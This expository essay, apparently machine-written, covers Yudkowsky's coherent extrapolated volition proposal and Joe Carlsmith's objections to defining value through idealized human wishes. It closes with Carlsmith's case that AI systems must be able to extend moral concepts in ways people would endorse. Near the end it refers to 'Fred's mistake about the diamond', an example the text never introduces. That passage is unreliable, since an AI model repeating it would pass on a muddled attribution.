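Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished they were, and had developed further together. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve. He says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred, which he himself thinks is never a good reason to kill. If he felt less hatred, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as something Fred truly wants.

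He described three signs that such predictions could go wrong. "Spread" means nobody can predict what the improved person would want. "Muddle" means the person's wishes contradict each other. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the improved wish to the person as they are now. The AI was to act only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agreed, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that might justify protecting today's cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. If the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop or call a programmer.

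The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised a problem for any view that defines what is valuable by people's idealized wishes. A robot with a fixed goal written into its program could be made more intelligent without changing that goal. Human beings have no such fixed goal. Their desires, habits and beliefs are tangled together, and idealization is supposed to turn them into a consistent set of values. So we can't pick the right idealization by checking that it leaves a person's values unchanged.

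Different idealizations could give different answers. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learned this would have to decide whether an ideal version of herself would have read it. She might call the book brainwashing before reading it, but afterward she would say it had opened her eyes. The order in which someone reads books and has experiences could also affect the values they end up with, even if they eventually read and experience everything.

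Letting people choose their own idealization does not help. Their present wishes about it may conflict or be mistaken, and asking what their idealized selves would choose is circular. A process that made someone love paperclips could also make them approve of the process. Their approval would no more show that the process was sound than agreement between two thermometers renumbered by the same rule would show that their readings were correct.

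Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light for reasons he can't currently follow. The present Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but his enlarged self calls this a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doubts that he has to obey. He concludes that such hypothetical selves have authority only if people choose to give it to them.

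Yudkowsky's proposal has a partial answer, because it limits action to where the extrapolations agree and takes little positive guidance from selves we can't understand. If nearly every reasonable way of improving people led them to reject torture, it would matter little which one the AI used. But someone first has to decide which changes count as improvements. Anyone can identify Fred's mistake about the diamond by opening the boxes, but we have no comparable way to check whether the altruist became wiser or was brainwashed.

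Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* treats the problem as a practical one for AI developers. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, sees philosophy as a way of extending concepts to new situations. He argues that AI systems must be able to do this in ways that people would endorse on reflection, and must also be disposed to do it. He calls the aim "human-like" philosophy because there may be no single correct way to extend a moral practice. People could still care about extending it in their own way, although they may not know clearly what that way is.
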